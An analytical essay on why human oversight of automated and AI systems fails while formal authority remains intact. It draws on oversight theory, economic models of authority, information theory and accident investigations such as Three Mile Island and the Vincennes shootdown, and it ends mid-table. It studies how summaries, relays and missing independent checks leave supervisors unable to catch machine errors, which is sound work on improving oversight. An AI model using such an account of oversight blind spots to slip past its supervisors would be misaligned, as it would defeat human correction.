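# Why human supervision of machines can fail while the chain of command is intact

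## Formal authority and real control over a machine

Human supervision of machines means making a person responsible for watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals, welfare agencies and armed forces all rely on it in some form, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the act classes as high-risk. The person is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, either by deciding whether to approve each thing it proposes or by watching and interrupting.

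An invented case shows how human supervision can fail while everybody keeps to the rules. At a container port, a computer system compares X-ray scans with shipping documents and recommends seizures. No seizure goes ahead until a customs officer approves it, and she may refuse any recommendation without giving a reason. One night the system pairs a container with the documents of another firm that has a similar name. The scan shows drums of cleaning fluid, which match the right documents, but the wrong documents list furniture, so the system recommends a seizure. The officer approves it after seeing only one line: "Seize container 4471. Undeclared chemicals likely. Confidence 93%."

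The supervisor had complete *formal authority*, the recognised right to approve, refuse, stop or override an action, but she lacked *real control*, the ability to notice that a machine is wrong and change the outcome in time. Suppose that two recommendations look identical on her screen, with the same wording and the same score, but only one is right. Any rule she applies to what the screen shows will treat them alike. She might refuse everything that scores below 90 per cent, but a programmer could build that rule into the system and she would no longer be needed. She can improve on the system's decisions only by using information that isn't on the screen, such as the fact that container 4471 left the port yesterday.

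Opinions differ on how far confidence scores remedy the problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, favours them. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines a confidence score as a statistical measure of how certain or reliable a prediction is, and asks institutions to display one with each output. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) states that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines, and do not by themselves make a human's approval meaningful. Both positions can be right. A score may help people sort weak recommendations from strong ones when the system is working from sound inputs. In the officer's case, the input was wrong, and the system computed the score from it.

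### Human in the loop, human on the loop

The officer is a *human in the loop* because the machine's proposal takes effect only after a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The port could put her on the loop by changing a setting so that every seizure went ahead after ten minutes unless she objected.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the metaphor of a loop hides the person's causal role, which is what matters. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, a role they call constitutive and compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them, a role they call corrective and compare to a switch. An influential scale of automation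 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) places the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux reply that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, while the scale records only a small increase in machine authority.

When the officer leaves her desk, seizures stop if the port needs her approval, but they all go through if she has only a veto. Requiring approval therefore protects against an absent supervisor, but not against one who is present and approves everything.

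A required approval may therefore provide no oversight at all. Baum and Laux hold that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, because the output still waits for it. But a sign-off can be necessary for an output without reducing its risks. They reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on every case without judgment meets none of these conditions. Approving routinely, without a judgment that could have gone the other way, is commonly called *rubber-stamping*. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces it to working conditions such as excessive speed, no access to the underlying data, or an institution that rewards fast decisions over verified ones.

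Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that oversight is by definition an on-the-loop role, so an approver who really oversees holds two roles. This distinction may make little practical difference. If the customs officer opened every container before signing, her signature would be both a necessary step and a real safeguard, whether she held one role or two. Their better reason for keeping the roles apart is that a person who helps run a process may lose the distance needed to judge it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently, using "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. They differ little from Baum and Laux on substance. They treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they deny that stating "a human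 is in the loop" shows meaningful supervision.

### The conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account of what the officer is missing. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person serves that purpose if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection in a workplace where nobody acts on objections.
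- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, which risks are present, which interventions are available and what each would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
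- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests. A hiring manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the top-ranked candidates has a conflict here.

The customs officer has causal power, since her refusal leaves the container with its owner. She is rested and conscientious, so she also meets the conditions of self-control and intentions. She has part of the epistemic access she needs, because she understands how to refuse and what a refusal does, but she cannot tell which recommendations she should refuse. The four conditions have to hold together, so more of one does not make up for a lack of another. Giving her the right to shut down the whole system would not help her spot the wrong documents.

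Overseers can also lack causal power over a system, however well they understand it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used to standardise school grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS adds that formal authority can also weaken in practice, because operators hesitate to overrule a system that may later turn out to have been right.

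These conditions are more useful for finding a fault than for certifying that none exists. They depend heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different degrees of knowledge and power. They regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to say how much is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a somewhat finer diagnosis of epistemic failures. On its account, successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the supervisor detect them and interpret them correctly. Training would help the officer detect and interpret cues, but the cue she needed, the shipper's name, was unavailable because it never appeared on her screen.

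Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. It follows that the officer is not morally responsible for the wrongful seizure, even though the port's records have her name on it. Gaube and colleagues warn of this "illusion of human control", in which an organisation gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do so. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for a link between power and knowledge in how supervisors see themselves. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. That result concerns what people felt, though, and the officer was in the opposite position, because she had a choice but lacked knowledge.

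### Relays, summaries and independent checks

Several relays stand between the container and the officer. A *relay* is a person or system that passes information to a decision-maker who does not see the source. At the port, one program turns the scan into a list of objects, another compares the list with the documents, and a third writes the line on the screen. That line is a *summary*, a shorter version of the material whose maker has chosen what to leave out. Doubt tends to disappear at this stage. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for the process by which weakly supported outputs become polished artifacts that no longer show their original uncertainty. Long before, the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon used the name *uncertainty absorption* for passing on conclusions in place of the evidence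 behind them. A record of *provenance*, which shows where a claim came from and which people and tools changed it on the way, would let the officer trace the recommendation back to the wrong firm's papers.

Tracing a claim is different from testing it. An *independent check* tests the machine's claim with evidence the machine did not produce or select. The officer could enter the container number in the port's own register and find the right documents. Opening the documents the system had attached would not be an independent check, because the system had selected them and they would only confirm the mismatch. Having a colleague read the same line would not help either. The EDPS recommends that more than one user independently oversee decisions with serious effects on individuals. This is sensible but not sufficient, because reviewers who work independently of each other can still both rely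 on the machine's evidence.

Reading a report means understanding it and judging whether it is coherent, and a careful reader will catch contradictions and absurdities. To test a report, someone has to look for something that would be different if the report were false. The officer's line was clear, coherent and plausible, so reading it more carefully would not have exposed the mistake. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a more detailed report gives readers more to compare with what they already know. An officer who saw the shipper's name, for example, might have recognised the mistake. But asking the system for a longer explanation mostly adds material to read and does little to test the report.

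Formal authority also does not give an officer time to test the machine's recommendations. If checking one recommendation against the register takes five minutes and the officer receives 200 in a shift, checking them all would take nearly seventeen hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists time among the things reviewers need, along with adequate information, competence and a practical ability to refuse.

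The officer who approved the seizure of the container had no evidence besides the machine's recommendation. Her failure therefore can't be put down to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence, although people often explain such failures that way. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. If the port displayed the register entry beside the recommendation and she approved the seizure anyway, one could reasonably suspect automation bias, and training or a different interface might help. Without the entry, warning her against excessive trust would only make her equally uneasy about every recommendation.

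### What different kinds of evidence can answer

It is hard to tell from the records organisations usually keep whether supervisors have real control. The simplest measure is the *override rate*, the share of all machine recommendations that reviewers change or refuse. The *detection rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, is more informative. Suppose that the port's system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and that the officer refuses 50. Her override rate is 5 per cent whichever 50 she refused. If she refused the 50 wrong ones, her detection rate is 100 per cent. If she refused 50 at random, she caught two or three of the errors on average, and her detection rate is about 5 per cent. Similarly, Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a reviewer who approves most outputs unchanged may be supervising a very good system or approving its outputs as a formality.

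Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One way to know is to plant errors, then count how many the reviewers find. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of empirical testing with checklists, on which an auditor ticks off that a stop button exists or that the supervisor has had training. Checklists take few resources, but they mainly record formal authority and its outward signs. Tests show whether people catch errors, but they take far more resources, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

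No single kind of evidence covers the whole subject. Organisation theory can explain why decision-makers come to depend on reports they cannot test, but not how often that ends badly. Accident investigators reconstruct what supervisors saw and when, so their findings can establish that a gap between authority and control contributed to a particular disaster, but they seldom examine the days on which someone caught the error. Accounts of AI-assisted targeting in recent wars bear on whether the same gap occurs under military pressure, as far as outsiders can verify them. Experimenters can measure how often people follow wrong advice because they planted the errors themselves. Other experiments measure what is lost when a finding is summarised. Records from public services, insurers and lenders show how often reviewers depart from a machine's recommendation under real workloads, but usually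 not whether they were right to. Studies of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can establish how much of an agent's activity its supervisor sees, and how soon. Trials of remedies test whether changing what supervisors see, or what they must do before approving, leads them to catch more of the machine's errors.

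## What theory says about approving decisions from reports

### Why a summary gives its maker influence

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993), first published in 1958, discussed uncertainty absorption long before software wrote summaries. For example, an analyst at an insurance company reads forty witness statements about a warehouse fire and writes to the claims director, "Probable cause: electrical fault." Six of the witnesses mentioned a smell of petrol, but the analyst thought them unreliable, perhaps rightly. The director can still decide whether to pay the claim, but the analyst has already decided whether anyone will look into arson, without the authority to do so and perhaps without noticing.

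Whoever writes the summary gains influence because the director chooses only among the actions that make sense given that summary. She can rarely correct its conclusion, since she would first have to know that it was the one to doubt, and a summary doesn't list what its author left out. Reading all forty statements would help, but that would mean repeating the analyst's work, which she cannot do for every claim. She will do it when something looks odd, but a competent summary of misjudged evidence does not look odd. And when she tells the board that the cause was electrical, she may also drop the word "probable".

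### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of this kind of dependence in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information. A boss can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will not want to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

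The model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who can carry out one project or none. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look alike until somebody investigates. The principal's investigation has probability *E* of revealing what every project is worth; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent's investigation works the same way, with probability *e*. Each chooses how hard to try, and raising the probability of success takes more effort the closer it is to certainty.

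The principal earns *B* from her favourite project and, on average, *αB* from the agent's favourite. The number *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree. In the simplest version, only two projects are worth considering. One earns her *B* and the other earns her nothing, so *α* is the probability that she and the agent prefer the same project.

If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, she accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because his proposal is worth something to her on average, while a project picked blindly could bring a heavy loss. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is therefore

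*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Let *B* = 1, *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.8. The principal holds formal authority in every case but actually decides 10 per cent of them. The agent decides 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), and in the remaining 9 per cent neither knows anything and nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is 0.1 + (0.81 × 0.8) = 0.748.

Her own investigations add little to that payoff, since she would still get 0.72 if she never looked into anything. The benefit of raising *E* is (1 − *αe*)*B* per unit, or 0.28 with these numbers, and it shrinks as the agent gets better. With *e* = 0.99 and *α* = 0.95, it is about 0.06. So a principal who correctly weighs the effort of checking against its benefit will check a better agent less, even if she is neither lazy nor too trusting.

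Overload and urgency, both familiar to supervisors of machines, push her further in the same direction. A principal with many subordinates spreads her attention over all of them, so each investigation takes her more effort and she learns less about each project. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week of investigation uses up part of its useful life, and Aghion and Tirole show that she will investigate only briefly. When *α* is high enough, she approves without investigating.

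The agent may also prefer to keep her uninformed. In an extension of the model, he can give her information that makes her own investigation easier. Let *β* be the share of his private benefit that he keeps, on average, when she chooses her favourite project instead of his. He gains from helping her only if *β* is greater than *e*, the probability that he is informed. An agent who is informed 90 per cent of the time will therefore stay quiet unless her choices would leave him, on average, with more than 90 per cent of the benefit he would get from his own. The people who report on a program's performance may have careers to protect, even though the program does not.

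The right to refuse still gives an uninformed principal some power. Suppose one project would lose her money and the agent has "hard" information, meaning evidence she can verify without effort or expense. She can withhold approval until he shows her evidence that rules out the losing project. The customs officer could do something similar by refusing every seizure that arrives without the shipper's name. If the agent's information is "soft", meaning the principal cannot verify it, she gets only more assertions when she asks for reasons.

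The model also covers a person on the loop. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent starts a project without asking and the principal may stop it later, at some loss to herself. She intervenes only if she would lose more by letting it continue. On this account, a supervisor with a veto will knowingly let small errors stand, so her silence does not show that she agreed.

### Where a machine breaks the model's assumptions

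Aghion and Tirole assume that an agent who has learned nothing says so and recommends inaction, because a blind choice could hurt him badly too. This assumption makes it safe for the principal to sign without reading, since any proposal that reaches her comes from someone who has looked at the projects and understood them.

A machine can give a wrong recommendation without indicating that it is a guess. Its designers could program it to abstain when its score is low, but the port's system gave its mistaken recommendation a score of 93 per cent.

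One more term in the formula shows how much depends on this. Let the machine always recommend something, and let a recommendation made without knowledge cost the principal *L* on average. If she approves everything that she has not investigated, her payoff becomes

*EB* + (1 − *E*)[*eαB* − (1 − *e*)*L*].

With the earlier numbers and *L* = 5, the payoff drops from 0.748 to 0.298, although the machine is informed as often as the human agent was. If *L* is greater than 7.2, she would do better to refuse everything she has not investigated herself. The benefit of her own checking rises from 0.28 to 0.78 per unit of *E*, so a supervisor who treats the machine like a subordinate who admits ignorance will estimate that benefit at little more than a third of its actual size.

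One of the model's main arguments for leaving subordinates alone also doesn't apply to machines. A human agent who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so close supervision reduces his initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its bosses have more subordinates than they can comfortably watch, because an overloaded boss has to leave them room to act. A program doesn't try less hard when someone checks its work, so an organisation that gives one officer 200 recommendations in a shift saves wages but gets no extra initiative from the program.

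### Losses along a chain of command

Aghion and Tirole's basic hierarchy has only two members. Thirty years earlier, Williamson modeled longer ones in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. He also wrote this fraction as *α*, but it doesn't measure agreement of interests, so this report uses *k*. If every handover preserves the same fraction, *n* handovers preserve *kⁿ*. A hierarchy with four levels has three handovers, so if each subordinate satisfies 80% of his superior's intentions (*k* = 0.8), the bottom level carries out 0.8³ = 0.512, or about half, of what the top intended.

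Williamson expected reports to lose detail on the way up and instructions to lose it on the way down. He took this idea from experiments in which people passed a text or a drawing along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. The loss occurs even if everybody in the chain shares the same goals, so hiring loyal staff, or designing a machine that pursues exactly what its owner wants, would not remove it.

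Extra levels are not always harmful, though. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, point out that a firm with 100 workers needs three levels if each manager handles ten people, and four if each handles five. Managers with five subordinates have more time for each, so more information may survive each handover. With *k* at 0.8, two handovers preserve 64 per cent of the information. Three handovers preserve more than that if the smaller groups raise *k* above about 0.86.

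A more serious difficulty is Williamson's assumption that what is lost at one level is never recovered at another. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected that effective monitoring can reduce errors as a message travels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. They are right about copies, but a manager who counts the stock on the shop floor herself is not relying on a copy, so she can correct errors introduced as reports were passed up to her. Williamson's formula describes organisations in which nobody makes such checks.

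Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation ends in "uncontrollability", even in a completely stable environment. They define this as a state in which a superior cannot correct problems effectively because she lacks the information to diagnose them. The definition is useful because it describes a superior who still has all her powers but can no longer tell where to use them. Their claim that this outcome is inevitable rests on a computer simulation of how the quality of communication changes over time. A simulation can show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real firms.

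### What processing cannot add to a report

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, makes the point about copies exact. Let *X* be the facts, *Y* a report on them, and *Z* a summary that someone or something produced from the report alone. The data processing inequality then holds:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, processing a report cannot add information about its source. Summarizing the report, translating it, scoring it, rewriting it more clearly or asking a second program to comment on it can at best preserve what it contained about the facts.

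If a statement is equally likely to be true or false, a report that is right 90 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information about it, where one full bit would establish whether the statement is true. If a relay then reverses one report in ten at random, the reader gets the right answer 82 per cent of the time and has about 0.32 bits. She cannot recover the lost information by studying the report she received.

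The condition "from the report alone" matters because a summariser that also consults the port's register can include more about the container than the scan report did. A summariser with general knowledge can also tell readers something new, for example that drums of a certain shape usually hold solvents. But that is knowledge about drums in general, and it would not reveal that the system had paired this container with another firm's papers.

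The inequality limits what a report contains, but people do not always absorb all of it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) argues that people with limited mental capacity tend to ignore some possibilities altogether when their information is noisy, and that merging several signals into one before people see them can reduce this. A director with ten minutes to read forty witness statements may well learn more from a good one-page summary. Summaries can therefore be useful despite the inequality, but a better-written summary cannot restore a fact that an earlier step removed.

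### Observability

Control engineers ask nearly the same question about the inside of a machine. They describe a system by its *state*, the quantities that determine how it will behave next, and its *outputs*, the quantities that instruments measure. A system is *observable* if someone who knows how it works and what commands it received can reconstruct its state from its outputs over a finite period.

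Suppose a train with covered windows runs on a straight track. Its state is its position and speed. If the driver has an instrument that shows position, she can work out the speed from how fast the reading changes, so the system is observable. If she has only a speedometer, she can calculate how far she has travelled but not where she started. Two trains that set out ten kilometres apart and receive the same commands will always show the same readings, so she cannot work out which of the two she is in, however well she calculates or however long she waits.

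The driver's controls work perfectly throughout, so someone who inspected only the throttle and brakes would find nothing wrong. She can drive the train to any point on the line and stop it there, but she would not know she had arrived. Engineers call the power to steer a system controllability and treat it as separate from observability, because a system can have either one without the other.

The customs officer's screen can likewise show the same line for a right and a wrong recommendation. She doesn't need full observability, because some differences would not change her decision. But she is worse off than the driver in another way, because the engineering definition requires an observer who knows how the system works, and few people who supervise software can predict what it will display for a given internal state.

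How much a supervisor sees also depends on how often the system needs her input. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements with tools from the theory of computation. It treats the machine as a program that may pause to get a person's answer to a question, and counts a question as real only if different answers can lead to different results. A bare power to stop the program does not count. Under *trivial monitoring* there are no real questions, and the person can only let the process continue or halt it. An *endpoint action* has one real question, whose answer is the final output. An *involved interaction* has several, possibly without limit. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, that is trivial monitoring. Offering several routes to choose from is an endpoint action, and working out the journey together with the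 driver is an involved interaction.

Under this classification, the customs officer does trivial monitoring, even though the port requires her approval for every seizure. Chiodo and colleagues argue that each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing at that point, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. They add that a formally equivalent arrangement may be useless in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions are manageable, but a single list of every combination of answers would have over a million entries.

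Chiodo and colleagues conclude that arrangements with the most human input have the greatest potential for safety. This seems right about potential, but they take the person as given in their formalism and do not require her answers to be correct. If the port's system had asked the officer five questions about the cleaning fluid and the furniture, all drawn from the wrong documents, she would have been much more involved but no better able to spot the mistake. They also see a drawback in close involvement, since the more a person and a machine produce a result together, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible for it.

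### Three approvers and one summary

Organisations often respond to doubtful recommendations by requiring more signatures. How much this helps depends on what the signatories can see.

If 100 wrong recommendations go through three approvers, and each independently catches half of the errors that reach her, 50 get past the first approver, 25 past the second, and 12 or 13 past the third (100 × 0.5³ = 12.5). If all three read the same summary and share the same blind spots, each can still catch half of the errors, but they catch the same half. The first approver stops 50, the other two find nothing further, and 50 pass. If the summary omits every sign of error, even careful approvers cannot pick out any of the 100. They could refuse some at random, but they would then refuse correct recommendations at the same rate.

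Real chains probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the summary hides all signs of error in 40 of the 100 recommendations, and each approver independently catches five in six of the other 60. Each approver still catches 50 of the 100 when tested alone, but together they let through the 40 hidden errors and hardly any others. Adding more approvers would not get the number below 40, but adding one person with access to the port's register might. An organisation that tests its approvers one at a time cannot tell whether the whole chain misses 12 errors, 40 or 50.

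Several approvers may also try less hard than one. Aghion and Tirole consider a firm with several equal owners, each of whom bears the whole burden of her own checking but receives only a fraction of the benefit. Under ordinary assumptions about how that burden grows with effort, they check less in total than a single owner would. The result can reverse if the burden rises very suddenly, because many people making a small effort then achieve more than one person can. In an approval chain, the effect could cancel the benefit of extra signatures. If having two colleagues lowered each approver's chance of catching an error from a half to a fifth, three independent approvers would let through 51 of 100 errors, one more than a single approver who relied on nobody.

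The person at the end of the chain must also decide how much three signatures should reassure her. *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (2013) illustrates this problem with a radio report and a newspaper report of the same disaster. The second report adds a good deal if the newspaper had its own source, but nothing if both outlets repeated the same one. For example, a claim might start with a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each report might be four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then raises the chance to about 31 per cent. A second, independent report raises it to 64 per cent, but a second report from the same source leaves it at 31. The paper describes a program that treats reports as independent until it finds evidence of a common source, then removes the extra weight. A final approver can make the same correction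 only if the file records what each signatory looked at.

### When it is rational to defer

One objection is that there is nothing wrong with approving what a better-informed agent proposes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal who does so acts in her own best interest. A supervisor who overrules a good machine on a hunch will usually make things worse.

The objection is often correct for a single decision. If a machine is right in 95 per cent of yes-or-no cases, an officer relying on her own impression is right in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 23 cases out of 100. The machine will be right in 19 of these and the officer in 4, so she should defer to the machine whenever they disagree. Experiments test how far this holds in practice by comparing people and machines working together with machines working alone.

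The advice changes when she has an independent check. If the port's register is right 99.5 per cent of the time, it is right in about nine out of ten cases where it disagrees with the machine. She should then follow the register, even though neither the machine's accuracy nor her own ability has changed. Deferring to the machine is rational when she has no better source, and the organisation that designed her job largely determines whether she has one.

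Even then, the supervisor needs good evidence that the machine is accurate, and that evidence cannot come from the machine's own reports. Somebody must have checked a sample of its recommendations against what turned out to be true. The check must also be recent, because a machine that was right 95 per cent of the time last year may be less accurate if the cargo has changed. A supervisor who always defers will not notice the change, because she never has the disagreements with the machine that would reveal it. The machine's rare errors must also be tolerable. In the modified formula above, blind approval stopped being worthwhile once the loss from an uninformed recommendation exceeded 7.2 times the gain from the best project. No error by a film recommendation service comes near that threshold, but an error in choosing a military target might far exceed it.

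Supervisors find it harder to judge agreement of interests with a machine than with a colleague. *α* can be low even though the software has no interests of its own, because its developers trained it to maximise something other than what the supervisor cares about, such as the number of seizures instead of the number of justified seizures.

Deferring to a machine in one case is also different from deciding how much authority it should have. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates the two in a formal model, in which an organisation first combines signals from experts, established models and AI systems into a belief about the situation, and then decides how much authority to delegate based on that belief. An officer can reasonably accept the recommendation on one container without the port concluding that it needs no other safeguards. If deferring really is the best she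 can do in every case, it is more honest to say that the machine decides and to stop counting her approval as a protection against its errors. Aghion and Tirole similarly distinguish rubber-stamping from a superior's deliberate choice to leave minor matters to her staff and keep the important ones.

### Quantities that nobody has measured

The numbers in these examples are assumptions. The formulas give the consequences of *E* = 0.1 or *k* = 0.8, but they cannot establish whether a given customs office, hospital or headquarters has values like these. Theory also cannot establish how often approvers share blind spots or how often a summary omits every sign of an error. The figure of 0.512 assumes three successive losses of a fifth, and experiments are needed to measure the losses in real relays.

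Aghion and Tirole call the measurement of real authority the key issue in testing their account. They suggest several indirect methods, including using questionnaires, asking whom decisions benefit, observing whose favour people seek within the organisation, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. They warn that this count needs correcting, because people do not propose what they expect to be refused. A low override rate could therefore mean that the boss has no real authority, or that she has so much that nobody bothers to challenge her.

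Research on current AI systems has not filled the gap either. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of how uncertainty about an output passes through systems built on language models, finds especially little evidence on what institutions do with that uncertainty once they are told of it. Even where audit records state the uncertainty, the literature offers little guidance on how it should affect the threshold for human review or the conditions for using the system.

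To find out whether a real supervisor was in the uninformed principal's position, investigators have to establish both what she saw at the time and what was true. Outside experiments, they usually get the powers and budget to do that only after a disaster.

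## What accident investigations found between 1979 and 2003

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

Early on 28 March 1979, a minor fault stopped the turbine of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let it out. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped to 2,205 pounds per square inch. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Part of the reactor's core melted.

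The operators had full authority over the plant and could have stopped the leak from the control room by closing a second valve on the same pipe, called the block valve. They left it open because a light on their panel seemed to show that the relief valve had already shut, but the light showed only that the electric power that opened the relief valve had gone off.

The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the valve's indicator light had been added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light was meant to tell operators more about the valve, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close, not whether the valve had closed. Such a light misleads operators only when the valve sticks, which is when they most need it.

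The operators had plenty of time to check the relief valve independently, using instruments that responded to the escaping water itself, including a gauge for the temperature in the pipe behind the valve. But that pipe had run hot for some time before the accident because of a small leak, so a high reading did not surprise anyone. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve was little help because it did not mention that the leak would continue until somebody closed the block valve.

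They also had no gauge for the depth of water over the reactor core. They inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling system. This normally works, but the stuck valve was at the top of the tank, so the level there rose while the core was losing water. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut back the flow, which was the right thing to do given what they believed.

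Three Mile Island Alert's account also mentions two other lights, which correctly showed that valves were closed on the pipes that supplied emergency water to the steam generators. An operator noticed that the pumps were running but missed both lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called the operators' actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident. It blamed those actions on poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and concluded that an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable". A single accident cannot establish that it was inevitable. A supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve, and the operators then closed the block valve, so the control room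 contained enough information for someone with a fresh view to identify the problem. The people who had been there from the start had not worked it out in more than two hours.

### USS Vincennes: how an airliner became a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis radar and missile system, the Navy's most advanced, tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit. The crew had only minutes to act, and Captain Will Rogers, who had the authority to fire, believed he was shooting at an F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

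Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony minute by minute. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks.

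The mistake about the aircraft's identity started with a radio code. Aircraft reply to radar queries with codes. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II codes. Flight 655 transmitted the Mode III code 6760 throughout. The crewman responsible for identification queried it with a device that received replies from one chosen area, which did not move with the aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civil and military traffic, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on, but the device was still receiving replies from the airport, and it picked up the Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

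The Mode II code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. The ship's main computer, which matches each code to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode II code for Flight 655. That record was correct, but a crewman had good reason to announce the wrong identification because another machine on board had accurately shown the code it received.

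According to the minute-by-minute account in the U.S. Department of Defense report, he announced a "possible F-14". Within the same minute, another crew member labelled the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen, and Rogers's adviser on air warfare reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the task force commander. Both had dropped the word "possible", an example of uncertainty absorption. About a minute later, an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark. The "F-14" label stayed on the screen, where everyone could still read it after the spoken objection had passed.

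When the aircraft appeared, the crew's identification supervisor looked at a timetable of civilian flights, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account from the US Navy's history office, adds that the room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The timetable gave the crew a check that didn't depend on radar, but it listed only scheduled times, so it couldn't show that the flight was late.

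### "Descending"

Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four flat screens, each 42 inches square. The screens could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. Somebody had to read the altitude from a small display at an individual console. Rogers did not usually use his own display because he thought his operators read them better than he did, so he learned altitudes mostly from voice reports.

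The ship's tapes show a steady climb, but several crew members remembered something else.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the ship's tapes (feet) | Altitude that crew members remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
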